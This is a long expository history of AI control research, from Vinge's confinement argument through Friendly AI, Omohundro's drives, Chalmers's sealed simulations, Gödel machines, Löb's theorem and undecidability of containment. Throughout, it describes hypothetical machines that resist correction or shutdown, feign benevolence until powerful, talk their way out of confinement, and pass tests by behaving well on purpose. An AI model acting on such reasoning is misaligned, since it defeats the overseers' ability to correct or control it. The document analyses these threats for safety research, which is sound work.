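Vinge's thought experiment also assumes that the confined machine wants to get out. The reader who imagines being locked in a house naturally wants to be free, as Wiener's Greek slave does, but a machine might not. Researchers later tried to prove what containment can and can't guarantee. Ordinary confinement has already failed against much weaker systems than Vinge had in mind. The OpenAI agents that got onto the internet in July 2026 had nowhere near a millionfold advantage over their keepers.

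### Rules and rivals

Drexler's other safeguard was to put rules into the machine's mind, which Vinge compares to the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction. Vinge argues that rules strict enough to be safe would leave the machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition between people would favour the more dangerous machine.

How much this matters depends on how much the rules reduce the machine's ability. Vinge imagines a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities, which could grant every safe wish and have 99.9 per cent of its time left over. Rules could halve such a machine's ability and its owner would hardly notice, unless he had a competitor. Some restraints also make a product worth more, as brakes do for a car.

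A dangerous machine also endangers its builder, so a builder who understood the risk would have a selfish reason to keep the rules. Competition rewards dropping them only if builders underestimate the danger or expect other people to bear it. With enough builders, at least one is likely to do so. If each of ten companies had an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging the risk, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them did.

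Vinge's expectation of a very fast transition is hard to reconcile with this argument. He thinks the post-human era might begin within a month or two of the first such machine, or even a day or two. Competition between finished products usually takes longer. If the first machine had good rules and pulled far ahead of the others, its rivals would have no time to exploit the handicap those rules imposed. Competitive pressure would come earlier, from builders racing to be first, because any time they spent on rules would delay them.

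### Prevention and delay

Vinge thinks that if the singularity can happen, it will. He writes that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and were "in deadly fear of it", because automation brings such economic and military advantages that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first.

That argument is convincing for a ban in one country. When Vinge extends it to all governments at once, it is less clear who the "someone else" would be. It would have to be a government that cheats or a group that hides from all of them, and their chances of success depend on how much equipment the work requires. Vinge expects the first such machines to need hardware substantially more powerful than a human brain. That would help inspectors at first, but less as computing gets cheaper.

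He also treats prevention as all or nothing. In Solomonoff's model, the 99 per cent cut in spending can't prevent the infinity, but it delays it by about 17 years. That delay could matter a lot if people used it to learn how to control the machines.

Vinge does leave people some control. "We are the initiators", he writes, and people can choose some of the initial conditions, though, as with an avalanche, it may be hard to tell which nudge is the right one. On this view, people have to exercise whatever control they have before the singularity.

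### Amplifying people instead

Vinge recommends intelligence amplification, using technology to make people more intelligent instead of building separate minds. He thinks this is probably easier, since human brains already embody solutions to the hardest problems, and that it lets people take part in what follows. He proposes projects including human-computer teams at chess tournaments, advisory programs that take guidance from their users, and direct links between computers and nerves.

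Vinge had hoped that amplifying human minds would be a clearly safer route, but he admits that he can't show it is. One of his reviewers warned that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge adds that people evolved to see competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than an amplified human one.

Vinge's argument that competition would lead people to remove the rules from machines also applies to teams of people and computers. A computer much faster than its human partner spends most of its time waiting, so a rival can gain an advantage by letting his computer run without waiting for a person. Competition would therefore tend to push people out of the teams. Amplified people also face a version of the goal stability problem. Vinge asks what fellow feeling a mind that has kept growing could have with its earlier self.

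For people who stay as they are, Vinge hopes at best for benign treatment, perhaps with "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". That would be comfortable but wouldn't give them control, because the supposed slaves could stop obeying whenever they liked. Vinge recalls that Good once proposed that people should treat their inferiors as they would want their superiors to treat them. He couldn't find the source, and most of his friends didn't believe in the rule.

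### The essay beside the equations

Sandberg regards Vinge's account of accelerating progress as a restatement of Good's and notes that Vinge gives no quantitative model. Vinge's case against confinement doesn't need one, because it concerns a single fast mind that would be just as hard to confine if nobody ever built a better one. The curves that Solomonoff and Moravec drew rise in the same way whether or not the machines are confined.

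Five years after Vinge's essay, the economist Hanson (1998) collected criticisms of it in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. In his reply, Vinge started from two claims: that superhuman intelligence is a plausible eventuality, and that it would make progress harder to understand than past advances. Vinge still needs his arguments about confinement, rules and competition to show that humans would lose control, because neither claim implies it.

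The four-year series gives an idea of how much warning people might have before an AI became as fast as Vinge's prisoner. If the AI researchers start at human speed, they are 32 times as fast about six weeks before the four years end, roughly a thousand times as fast a day and a half before the end, and a million times as fast, like the prisoner, with two minutes left. Real chip production would halt the series long before that, but even in its earlier stages, people who had tested their confinement measures on one version of the machine would have less time to prepare for the next.

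## Building the right goals into the first machine, 2001 to 2010

Vinge doubted that people could confine a machine far faster than themselves, but he thought they could choose some of its starting conditions. One of these is the machine's goal, the result it acts to bring about. If its makers choose the right goal before it starts improving itself, they may not need to confine it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, turned this idea into a research programme at the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI.

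### Friendly AI

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used the term "Friendly AI" for machines that plan in the real world and whose actions benefit people and don't harm them. The term describes behaviour, so a Friendly AI need not have anything like human feelings of friendship. He ruled out any method that relies on the machine having limited intelligence or believing something false, because the method would fail once the machine had improved enough. He also told designers to assume that nobody could restrain the machine by force.

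Yudkowsky called these assumptions conservative in the engineer's sense. A bridge's engineers are being cautious if they prepare for ten times the likely traffic, most of it heavy trucks, whereas a company forecasting the bridge's toll revenue is being cautious if it expects half the likely traffic. For Friendly AI, the cautious assumption is a takeoff lasting weeks or hours, in a machine that redesigns itself without human help and could probably hide unfriendly thoughts from its programmers. A design that is safe under those conditions should also be safe in a slower takeoff. Yudkowsky also thought the very fast takeoff was the most likely case.

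The analogy has a weakness. A bridge strong enough for tanks will also carry a small car, but a method designed for a takeoff without human input makes no use of human supervision, which might be the best safeguard in a slower takeoff. Someone who prepares only for the worst case may neglect methods that work only in milder cases.

Friendly AI also differs from the built-in rules that Drexler proposed and Vinge criticised. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* explains that a rule added on top of a machine's goals is an obstacle to those goals. The machine will look for ways round it, and the people who wrote the rule then have to outthink a superhuman opponent. A machine whose own goal is to avoid harming people has no reason to look for a way round that goal. But *harm* is hard to define, and if it means pain, the machine could rewire people so that they feel none.

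Yudkowsky thought the programmers would almost certainly make mistakes, but he required that the first version to pass human level contain no unrecoverable error. He therefore wanted the machine to help correct its own goals. He distinguished between what the machine knows about being Friendly, its ability to learn more, and its desire to learn more, and he thought the last was the problem unique to Friendly AI. For example, programmers might teach a medical machine always to prolong life, and later realise that patients may refuse treatment. A machine that simply has the goal of prolonging life would continue to pursue it, while one that wants to learn what its programmers meant would treat their change of mind as useful information.

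### Why correction might come too late

Yudkowsky (2007) returned to the subject in a chapter drafted for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (published in 2008), with a story about army researchers who trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network passed their tests, but it had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones, because the researchers had photographed all the tanks under cloud. Yudkowsky couldn't find a first-hand report, and the story may be a legend. The coin experiment, however, is a real case of the same fault, which appeared only when researchers moved the coin.

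A fault in a self-improving machine's goals could be exposed as the machine becomes more capable. A machine built to make people smile may have to please them while it is weak. Once it is powerful enough, it might get more smiles by manufacturing tiny smiling faces. Its programmers would discover the mistake only when the machine had also become able to resist correction.

Yudkowsky thought the increase in a machine's intelligence could be abrupt, and compared it with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each fission led on average to 1.0006 others, enough to double the reaction about every two minutes. If the average had been slightly below 1, the reaction would have died away. Similarly, a small improvement in design might turn a machine whose gains are shrinking into one whose gains build on each other. He concluded that designers shouldn't count on being able to monitor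 the machine, rewrite it against its will, or keep control of a button that dispenses its rewards.

He also expected the first such machine to decide the outcome for everyone. In his 2001 scenario, it develops advanced technology so quickly that it has, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". Whether one machine could gain such power depends heavily on how fast it improves. A machine that doubles its ability every month would be eight times as capable as a similar rival three months behind, while one that doubles every year would be only 19 per cent more capable with the same lead. In the slower case, several machines with different goals might influence the outcome, and people would have longer to correct them.

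Even complete success would not leave people in control in the sense defined earlier. Yudkowsky wrote that a perfect Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was, so it would sometimes have to overrule them. In his most extreme scenario, a machine he calls a Sysop runs all the matter in human space like an operating system and makes it physically impossible to harm anyone without their consent. People would have great freedom, but they couldn't dismiss the Sysop unless its goals allowed it. *What is Friendly AI?* says, "If the AI ever stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." Yudkowsky argued that humans evolved a tendency to abuse power and a machine need not have one, but if he was wrong, nobody could take the power back.

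### The argument for goal stability

The plan therefore needs a reason to think the machine's goals would survive its improvements. Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, gave the best-known one in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that almost any sufficiently capable system with a goal will tend to improve itself, preserve its goal, protect itself and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives. They arise because they are useful for almost any goal, so programmers need not put them in.

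Yudkowsky illustrated goal preservation with Gandhi, who doesn't want to kill people. In the version told in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), someone offers Gandhi a pill that he knows will make him want to kill. He will probably refuse it, because taking it would lead to killings.

1. A machine has a goal and chooses the actions that it expects to serve that goal best.
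2. Its available actions include modifying itself and building a successor.
3. It judges those actions by the goal it has now, not the one it would have afterwards.
4. A future version with a different goal would usually do less for the present one.
5. The machine can predict which changes would alter its goal.
6. It will therefore usually avoid those changes and give its successors the same goal.

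Step 3 is central to the argument. After taking the pill, Gandhi might be glad he took it, but he decides beforehand.

Step 4 includes the word "usually" because a machine might accept a change to its goals in exchange for greater ability. Suppose a chess robot wins 1,000 games a year, and an upgrade would make it four times as fast but also make it want to spend half its time on draughts. It would then win about 2,000 games of chess a year, so it should accept the upgrade unless it can find one without the side effect. If ten upgrades in a row each quadrupled its speed and gave half its time to some new game, it would end up spending less than 0.1 per cent of its time on chess, even though every upgrade had served the goals of the version that accepted it.

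In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk about the paper, Omohundro (2009) mentions three exceptions. Two are rather contrived, such as a machine whose goal concerns the contents of its own goal memory. He credits the third to Carl Shulman, one of Yudkowsky's co-authors. A machine might give itself a desire to retaliate whatever the consequences, and show this to its rivals to deter them. So even a machine with harmless goals could have a reason to adopt a dangerous one.

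Accidents could also corrupt a machine's goal. Yudkowsky and his colleagues pointed out that a self-improving machine might make a million successive changes to its code. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goal, the goal would have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all. Raising that to 99 per cent would require an error rate of about one in 100 million. The group hoped strong guarantees might be possible because computer chips are almost perfectly deterministic. Engineers can inspect Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, and see that it searches for winning positions, even though they can't tell whether it will win. Later researchers tried to prove similar properties of machines that rewrite themselves.

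### Bad goals are just as stable

None of the six steps requires the goal to be good. A murderer who enjoys killing would refuse a pill that made him gentle, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill. A machine that starts with a bad goal will try to give that goal to its successors.

It will also try to keep people from changing it. A programmer who wants a chess robot to play draughts as well threatens its chess, and so does anyone who wants to switch it off. Omohundro thought the machine would treat barriers as just another problem to solve. If the programmers made it averse to changing its own code, for example, it could build a second machine to do the work. He called keeping such systems from improving themselves "a hopeless task" and recommended getting their goals right instead.

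A goal that is almost right causes the same difficulty, because the machine will protect the mistake along with the rest. MIRI gives the example of a machine built to maximise human happiness, which might find it easiest to alter people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Even an exact copy of human values could be a mistake. Yudkowsky and his colleagues note that an AI built with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

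Their suggested remedy is to have the machine do what people would have told it to do if they knew everything it knows and could think as fast. The goal's definition would stay fixed while its content improved. But people couldn't check the machine's answer, because they don't know what it knows. They would have to accept its account of their own better judgement.

Yudkowsky's machine that wants to learn deals with the problem more directly and makes goal stability useful, because a machine that wants to accept correction will also want its successors to accept it. This is close to corrigibility, which Paul Christiano later made the basis of a different approach. However, a machine that treats corrections only as information has a reason to accept them only while it thinks its programmers know something it doesn't. Once it is confident that it understands their wishes better than they do,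 it may regard a correction as their error.

Yudkowsky and his colleagues warn that a machine with bad goals might imitate benevolence until it was powerful, since people would destroy it if they knew its goals. *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) treats the choice between fighting and cooperating as a comparison of expected gains. Suppose a machine could achieve 100 units of its goal by winning a conflict with humanity, none by losing and 40 by cooperating. It should fight only if its chance of winning is above 40 per cent. People could therefore influence a weak machine by offering it better terms or reducing its chance of winning. But if the machine expects to become stronger, the same calculation favours cooperating now and fighting later.

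### Unclear goals, changing concepts and unpredictable successors

Many systems have no clear goal, which would undermine step 1. Omohundro accepted that a system's first goals might be only implicit in its algorithms, but he expected self-improvement to make them explicit. He used an argument from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, wasting time and money. A system that examined itself would notice such inconsistencies and remove them, until it behaved as if it had a consistent scale of values, which economists call a utility function.

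This may show that the system will end up with some consistent goal, but not which one. The traveller can break the circle by giving up any one of the three preferences, and that choice determines whether the favourite city is Memphis, New York or Chicago. The argument for goal stability applies only after the system has made such a choice. Until then, the system may have no settled goal to defend, and people may find it easier to influence.

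Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, objects to step 1 for another reason. He argues that a utility function is a poor way to specify goals when several objectives matter and cannot be reduced to one another. On this view, designers should avoid building the kind of machine the argument describes. Omohundro would reply that a machine built differently might turn itself into that kind.

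Peter de Blanc, a researcher associated with the Singularity Institute, raised a problem for step 3 in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). A machine's goal is defined in terms of its model of the world, and a better model may not contain those terms. Suppose the goal is to protect living things, and the machine's first model labels every object as alive or not. If the machine replaces that model with one made of molecules, nothing in the new model carries the label, and a virus is hard to classify. The machine still has its goal but can no longer use it to rank its options.

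De Blanc suggested matching the states of the old model with states of the new one that behave as similarly as possible, and carrying the values across. The result may not agree with what people would have meant, and the old goal can't settle whether it does, because the machine has to translate the goal before applying it. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) still listed the problem as open. Luke Muehlhauser directed MIRI at the time, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed an institute at Oxford, later wrote at length about methods of control.

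Step 5 may be the most doubtful, because the successor is supposed to be more intelligent than the machine that has to predict it. Yudkowsky and his colleagues say most goals should be stable only if the AI "can correctly project the result of its own self-modifications". Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, prove that no general procedure can decide, for every possible modification, whether it would be an improvement. They also find no evidence that current language models can fully simulate their own workings. The proof doesn't rule out safe self-improvement, because a machine could restrict itself to changes it can check.

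A machine that can't predict its successor's goals may decline to build one. Good had imagined a selfish machine that refuses to design its replacement, but a machine devoted to humanity could also refuse, out of caution. The intelligence explosion would then stall until the machine learned to make better predictions. A less careful machine would go ahead and might lose its original goals. Competition could favour the less careful machine, as Vinge feared it would favour one without rules. Developers could also train the successor themselves, whatever the present machine preferred.

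### Chalmers's argument and its defeaters

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers included such refusals in a more careful version of Good's argument. He used "AI" for machines of at least human-level intelligence, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for machines at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each of his argument's three premises, and its conclusion, holds only if there are no "defeaters".

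1. People will create AI before long, which for Chalmers means within centuries.
2. AI will lead to AI+ within decades.
3. AI+ will lead to AI++ within decades.
4. AI++ will therefore exist within centuries.

For the second premise, Chalmers argued that people will probably create AI by a method that they can extend, as programmers can usually improve a program. Ordinary reproduction, by contrast, creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't extend it to produce something far more intelligent.

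For the third, he supposed that a more intelligent system is proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. If each machine could build one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, on some suitable scale, the 73rd successor would be about a thousand times as intelligent as the first machine. If the gains instead halved each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, no successor would ever be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first machine.

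A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers's examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. He thought a lack of motivation was more likely to prevent an explosion than a lack of ability. MIRI records that he still put the probability of an intelligence explosion by 2100 at more than one half.

In Good's argument, control was a condition of the good outcome, but Chalmers also made it relevant to whether the explosion happens. If every government closed its AI laboratories, that would be active prevention, which is a defeater, and his conclusion would still be true because it makes no prediction when there is one. The argument is therefore compatible with complete human control and with none. People create the first AI, so their reluctance can stop it, but machines do the designing in the step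 from AI+ to AI++, so human reluctance then matters only if people can still impose it.

### Constraints on values and a sealed world

Chalmers divided the ways to make an intelligence explosion safe into internal constraints, which shape a machine's values, and external constraints, which limit what it can do regardless of its values.

Internal constraints might be easiest to build into machines based on human brains, since these would probably start with values like ours. For other machines, Chalmers thought much depended on whether intelligence and values are independent. If they are, as a view going back to David Hume holds, a very intelligent machine could pursue any goal. A view associated with Immanuel Kant holds instead that a sufficiently rational machine would recognise moral truths and act on them. Muehlhauser and Bostrom take the Humean view and point out that some intelligent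 people are immoral.

The Kantian view conflicts with step 3 of the argument for goal stability. A machine that revised its goals through reasoning might abandon a bad goal, but it might also abandon the concern for humans that its designers gave it. On Hume's view, designers can hope that the machine will keep the values they chose, but they can't expect it to correct a mistake in them. Chalmers warned that values could be disastrous without being hostile. If a powerful machine valued scientific progress and was indifferent to human existence, people shouldn't expect to survive in the long run.

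Chalmers's main external constraint was to run the machine in a sealed simulated world that gave it no information about the world outside and no means of acting there. An intelligence explosion could then take place inside without affecting anyone. He concluded that a perfect seal would be impossible, or at least pointless. The system has to affect people to be of any use, and even watching it lets information out, because what observers see influences what they do. A machine that understood its observers could, like Vinge's prisoner, offer them something useful that also helped it escape.

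Keeping information about the real world out of a simulation is easier, but designers may leave clues in whatever they build. A machine might infer from oddities in its simulated physics that somebody had made its world, and perhaps learn something about its makers. Current language models would start with far more information about the real world, because they learn from human writing.

Talking to the machine is even riskier. Yudkowsky had played a confined AI in text conversations and persuaded some of the people playing his guards to let him out. A few role-plays are weak evidence about a real laboratory, although a superhuman machine would presumably be more persuasive than Yudkowsky. MIRI adds that the machine's owners would always be tempted to release it, because it could achieve more with access to the internet.

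Chalmers recommended using both kinds of constraint, by giving machines the right values and developing the first AI and AI+ systems in simulated worlds. Developers could then study a machine's behaviour before deciding whether to release it. But if information about the observers leaks into the simulated world, a machine with bad values can pass this test by behaving well on purpose, even if nothing has leaked out.

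## What can be proved about machines that rewrite themselves

A mathematical proof would give more assurance than the tests Chalmers proposed, because it can cover every possible situation, including those nobody has tried. From 2003 onwards, several researchers asked what could be proved about a machine that changes its own code or builds its successor.

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a machine that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. He named the design after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed in 1931 how a mathematical statement can refer to itself.

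The machine runs two programs side by side. One deals with the outside world, for example by steering a robot. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, u. In Schmidhuber's standard version, u is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The search looks for a new program together with a proof of this statement:

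u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep the present program)

When the machine finds such a proof, it switches. The new program may overwrite almost everything, including the proof search.

The right-hand side includes the value of rewrites found later, because a machine that keeps its present program also keeps searching. Suppose one rewrite would raise the expected reward from 50 to 60, but another day's search would reduce the reward by 1 and turn up a rewrite worth 70. Keeping the present program is then worth 69, so the statement is false for the first rewrite and the machine should wait. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem uses this idea to show that whenever the machine rewrites itself, the rewrite is worth more than waiting for any alternative the search would find later.

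The theorem assumes that designers can write u in a formal language and that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they don't lead to a contradiction. Consistent axioms can still be false. For example, an axiom could be that a fuel depot is north of the robot when it is to the south. The robot may then prove that it should rewrite itself to go north, even though that rewrite would be optimal only if the axioms were true.

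The machine also ignores any improvement that it can't prove is one, and Gödel's work implies that there will always be true statements it can't prove. Schmidhuber replies that where no proof exists, humans can't do much either. But engineers rarely prove that an improvement will work. They try it and keep it if the results are good, so a machine that requires proof may reject changes that people would make.

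Schmidhuber considered whether the machine could replace its utility function with a bogus one that yields huge rewards. He answered that it would first have to prove that the replacement was useful according to its current function. The design therefore keeps the machine's goal stable, whether that goal is good or bad.

Schmidhuber wanted to remove the need for human effort, and his design treats humans only as part of the machine's environment. His formula for u allows for the machine extending its lifespan, and he suggests that a machine with a hundred years to live might spend ten of them building faster hardware from the resources around it. Suppose such a machine receives one unit of reward a year and learns that its owners will switch it off after the first year. A rewrite that let it prevent the shutdown would raise its expected reward from 1 to about 100. If the machine could prove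 this and found nothing better, it would make the change, and the change would be optimal in the theorem's sense.

### Löb's theorem

Schmidhuber's machine has to prove that a rewrite is useful given all its later effects, including further rewrites based on proofs it hasn't found yet. The machine might reason that its future self will act only on proofs, and that whatever its future self proves will be true. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined why a machine can't generally prove the second claim. In this literature, an agent "tiles" if it creates similar or better versions of itself, which do the same in turn (*Tiling agents*, an entry on the forum LessWrong).

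The obstacle comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a proof system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Write T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ", and □φ for the statement, expressed inside T, that T proves φ. Then:

If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

In words, if T can prove that a statement is true provided that it is provable in T, then T can already prove the statement. For example, if T could prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove even this modest claim about its own reliability, which is surprising because one would expect a sound system to be able to prove that its own proofs are reliable.

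The theorem has a short proof. It uses Gödel's method to construct a sentence, ψ, that T can prove is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ".

1. Suppose T proves ψ. It then proves "if T proves ψ, then φ". It also proves "T proves ψ", since it can check its own proofs, and so it proves φ. T can follow this reasoning itself, which gives T ⊢ (□ψ → □φ).
2. The theorem assumes that T ⊢ (□φ → φ). Together with step 1, this gives T ⊢ (□ψ → φ).
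3. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T ⊢ ψ.
4. T can check that proof as well, so T ⊢ □ψ. Step 2 then gives T ⊢ φ.

### Why a machine can't approve its own copy

A hypothetical parent machine performs an action only if T proves that the action achieves its goal, G. It considers building a faster, more capable child that follows the same rule with the same T and G.

The parent can't list everything the child will do without doing all the child's thinking itself. Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, named reasoning under this limit after Vinge. They wanted a machine to reason reliably about its future versions even if those versions are far more intelligent. An Alignment Forum article of the same name explains that such reasoning must be more abstract than predicting exact outputs. The parent therefore needs a general proof that covers any action the child might take.

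1. The child performs an action only if T proves that the action achieves G. The parent can learn this from the child's code.
2. So if the child performs action a, then □(a achieves G).
3. To conclude that a really does achieve G, the parent needs □(a achieves G) → (a achieves G).
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that it can already prove to achieve G.

The parent can therefore approve the child's actions only by finding a separate proof for each, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable child. The parent would have the same difficulty with an exact copy of itself. The difficulty comes from the standard of proof and can arise even when the child is safe.

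### Ways round the obstacle

If the designers added an axiom stating that everything T proves is true, including what T proves using the new axiom, T would be inconsistent by Löb's theorem. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including that any action achieves G, so the machine would approve every successor instead of none.

A machine can safely assume that a *weaker* system is reliable. Let T0 be ordinary arithmetic, let T1 be T0 plus the assumption that whatever T0 proves is true, and so on. A parent that uses T2 can approve a child that uses T1, which can approve a grandchild that uses T0, so a machine that starts with T50 can approve a line of fifty handovers. But each machine can prove less than its maker, and the last can't approve a successor. A faster child with a weaker logic might still be more useful, but an intelligence explosion with no fixed end would eventually use up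 any number of levels.

Another option is to keep the proof system and the program that checks proofs unchanged, and let the machine improve everything else. People would vouch for the proof system themselves, as mathematicians rely on arithmetic without requiring it to prove its own consistency. Every successor would have to submit its actions to the same checker. No successor could improve the logic or replace a false axiom, and somebody would have to make sure that none bypassed the checker.

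Some researchers gave up certainty instead. Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues showed in 2013 that a system can, in principle, assign almost exactly correct probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a partial way around the obstacle. Their 2026 design requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited number of simulated steps, so a successor that behaves well for those steps and does harm afterwards could pass.

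Even when self-trust causes no contradiction, it can make a machine fail at its task. In what Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox, a machine has to press a button once, on any day. Each day it concludes that the next day's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it waits. Every version reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed.

The most important later advance was *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI. It describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The algorithm might give a 10 per cent probability that some distant digit of pi is a 7, and revise the figure as it calculates further. The paper treats these probabilities as prices in a market where a share in a true statement eventually pays one dollar. Its criterion for good reasoning is that no trader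 with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

An algorithm that meets this criterion learns to trust its future beliefs. Roughly, if it supposes that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 90 per cent, then under that supposition it already gives the statement a probability of about 90 per cent or more. Löb's theorem prevents a proof system from endorsing its future proofs in general, but a reasoner that uses probabilities can come close to this kind of trust.

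Logical induction did not give machines a practical way to approve successors. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. The trust it establishes also concerns only what the same algorithm will believe after more thought, but a parent that builds a child of a different design needs to know both what the child will believe and what it will do.

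### Which machines keep their goals

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave the parent and the child the same goal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Tom Everitt and colleagues asked when a machine would want to keep its goal. They compared three ways a perfectly rational machine might value its future.

Suppose a chess machine expects to win six of its next ten games. It could instead rewrite its goal so that every game counts as a win, after which it would stop trying and lose all ten. The table shows the value each kind of machine would put on the two options.

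| Type of machine | How it values the future | Keep the goal | Rewrite it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have at the time | 6 | 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming that a rewrite won't change how it plays | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | By its present goal, foreseeing how a rewrite would change its play | 6 | 0 | Keeps |

Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic machine makes only those changes that leave its behaviour optimal by its original goal. The informal argument for goal stability assumed that a machine judges changes by its current goal. Their results show that this is true of one kind of machine, which designers have to choose. Schmidhuber's machine is realistic, since it judges a new utility function by the old one. The theorem also requires the goal to be about the world and not the machine's own code,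 which excludes the more contrived exceptions Omohundro mentioned.

Each type has a drawback for human control. A realistic machine has a reason to resist owners who want to change its goal, as Omohundro warned. An ignorant machine wouldn't resist, because it doesn't foresee what the change would do, but it might rewrite itself by accident. A hedonistic machine would welcome any new goal that was easy to satisfy, and would probably find an easier one than its owners had in mind. A corrigible machine would help people correct it, but none of these three has a reason to do so.

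The proof assumes that the machine predicts the effects of a rewrite perfectly, which was also the most doubtful step in the informal argument.

### A perfect test for harm

People might prefer to check machines from outside, by testing whether each new program will harm anyone. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued that no such test can give the right answer for every program. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in 2021.

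They started from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this correctly in every case. If such a program existed, a programmer could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop, then does the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

Alfonseca and colleagues then showed that a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem. This kind of argument is a reduction.

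1. Suppose that a test, Harm, correctly decides for every program and input whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any program, P, and any input, I, and ask whether P stops on I.
3. Write a new program that first runs P on I, sealed off from the outside world, and then performs an action that harms people.
4. The new program reaches the harmful action only if P stops. It therefore harms people if P stops on I, and otherwise doesn't.
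5. Applying Harm to the new program therefore reveals whether P stops on I. Since no program can decide that in every case, Harm can't exist.

For example, P could search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. The new program is then harmless if there is no such number, which is what Goldbach's conjecture claims. A perfect test for harm would have to settle this conjecture, which mathematicians have worked on since 1742.

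To apply the result to a superintelligent machine, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can run any program and that it has at least one harmful action available. Both assumptions are plausible. Their definition of containment is much more demanding, because it requires a method that blocks the machine whenever it would do harm and lets it act whenever it wouldn't. A method that always blocks the machine prevents the harm but fails this definition. So does a cautious test that approves only the programs it can prove harmless, because it also rejects some safe ones. The theorem rules out neither method. As *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out, an algorithm may still answer the halting problem for some inputs.

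Alfonseca and colleagues tried to show the practical difficulty with "busy beavers", the simple abstract computers that print the most symbols before stopping among all those of the same size. When they wrote, nobody knew the winner for machines with five internal states, because about 40 candidates seemed to run forever but nobody had proved that they did. The researchers argued that a superintelligence would be harder to analyse than these tiny programs. In 2024, an online collaboration settled the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof, which showed that the winner was the record holder from 1989, a machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. It is now known whether each program of that size stops, although no general method exists for deciding this for all programs.

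### Building a program that people can check

An overseer who must judge every possible program may have to judge the contrary one, but a developer can choose which program to write. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) base their reply on this in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They accept that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, but propose starting with a few components already proved safe and combining them only in ways that preserve safety. Every system in the resulting infinite family is safe by construction.

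A question about a neural network can be decidable in principle but take too long to answer in practice. A single pass through an ordinary network takes a fixed number of calculations, so it always stops. If the input has L bits, someone could check the network's output for all 2^L possible inputs. For a black-and-white image of 8 by 8 pixels, that would take about 585 years at a billion checks a second.

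Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter, a judging program that examines each output and replaces any it rejects with an acceptable standard response. The combined system then never produces an output the judge would reject, however bad the network is. They acknowledge that the difficulty now lies in writing the judge. A judge that only checks whether a number lies between 0 and 1 is easy to write. But Vinge's prisoner gives advice that looks helpful, and a judge would have to work out what would happen if people followed it.

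The guarantee can also fail when a system runs in a loop. Software that repeatedly calls a language model, as AI agents do, may never stop, and a judge that waits for the final result may then have nothing to examine. Melo and colleagues want such systems to contain a counter that forces them into a final state after a set number of steps. People could then inspect the system before restarting it. They add that a system that always stops isn't necessarily aligned, but a program could in principle check whether it is.

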